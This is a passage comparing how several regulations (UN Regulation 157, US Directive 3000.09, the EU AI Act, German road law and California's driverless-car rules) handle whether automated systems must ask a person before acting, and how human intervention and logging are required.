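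United Nations Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. When such a system can't continue, it must call on the driver, who is sitting in the car, to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the call. The US weapons directive doesn't set a minimum waiting time.

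California's rules are mostly about contact and intervention, and none of the measures described here requires a car to ask for help. To test a car with no driver, a company needs a link that shows a remote operator the car's location and status and lets the operator talk to passengers. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires a voice device that lets emergency workers near the car speak to a remote operator. Emergency officials can also order a company to direct its cars away from an area, and the company must do so within two minutes. Such an order could help in an event like the San Francisco power cut, but it depends on officials noticing the problem.

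| Rule | Must the machine ask? | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | When it can't stay within its limits, unless it ends the engagement | Yes for supervised weapons. Others need procedures for deactivation, but not constant supervision |
| Geneva principles (2019) and report (2023) | No | Not specifically |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes |
| German Road Traffic Act | Yes, before a manoeuvre that would break traffic rules | Yes, at any time |
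| UN Regulation 157 | Yes, but it asks the driver in the car | Yes, the driver |
| California's rules for driverless cars | No | Partly, through remote staff and emergency officials |

To enforce a duty to ask, inspectors also need records that show when a system should have asked but didn't. German law requires a car's owner to record how many alternative manoeuvres the supervisor approved, and when, but those records don't show missed questions. The EU act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and, in most cases, requires the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. Those logs could support an audit if they include the evidence behind each decision, though the act doesn't require systems to ask anything.
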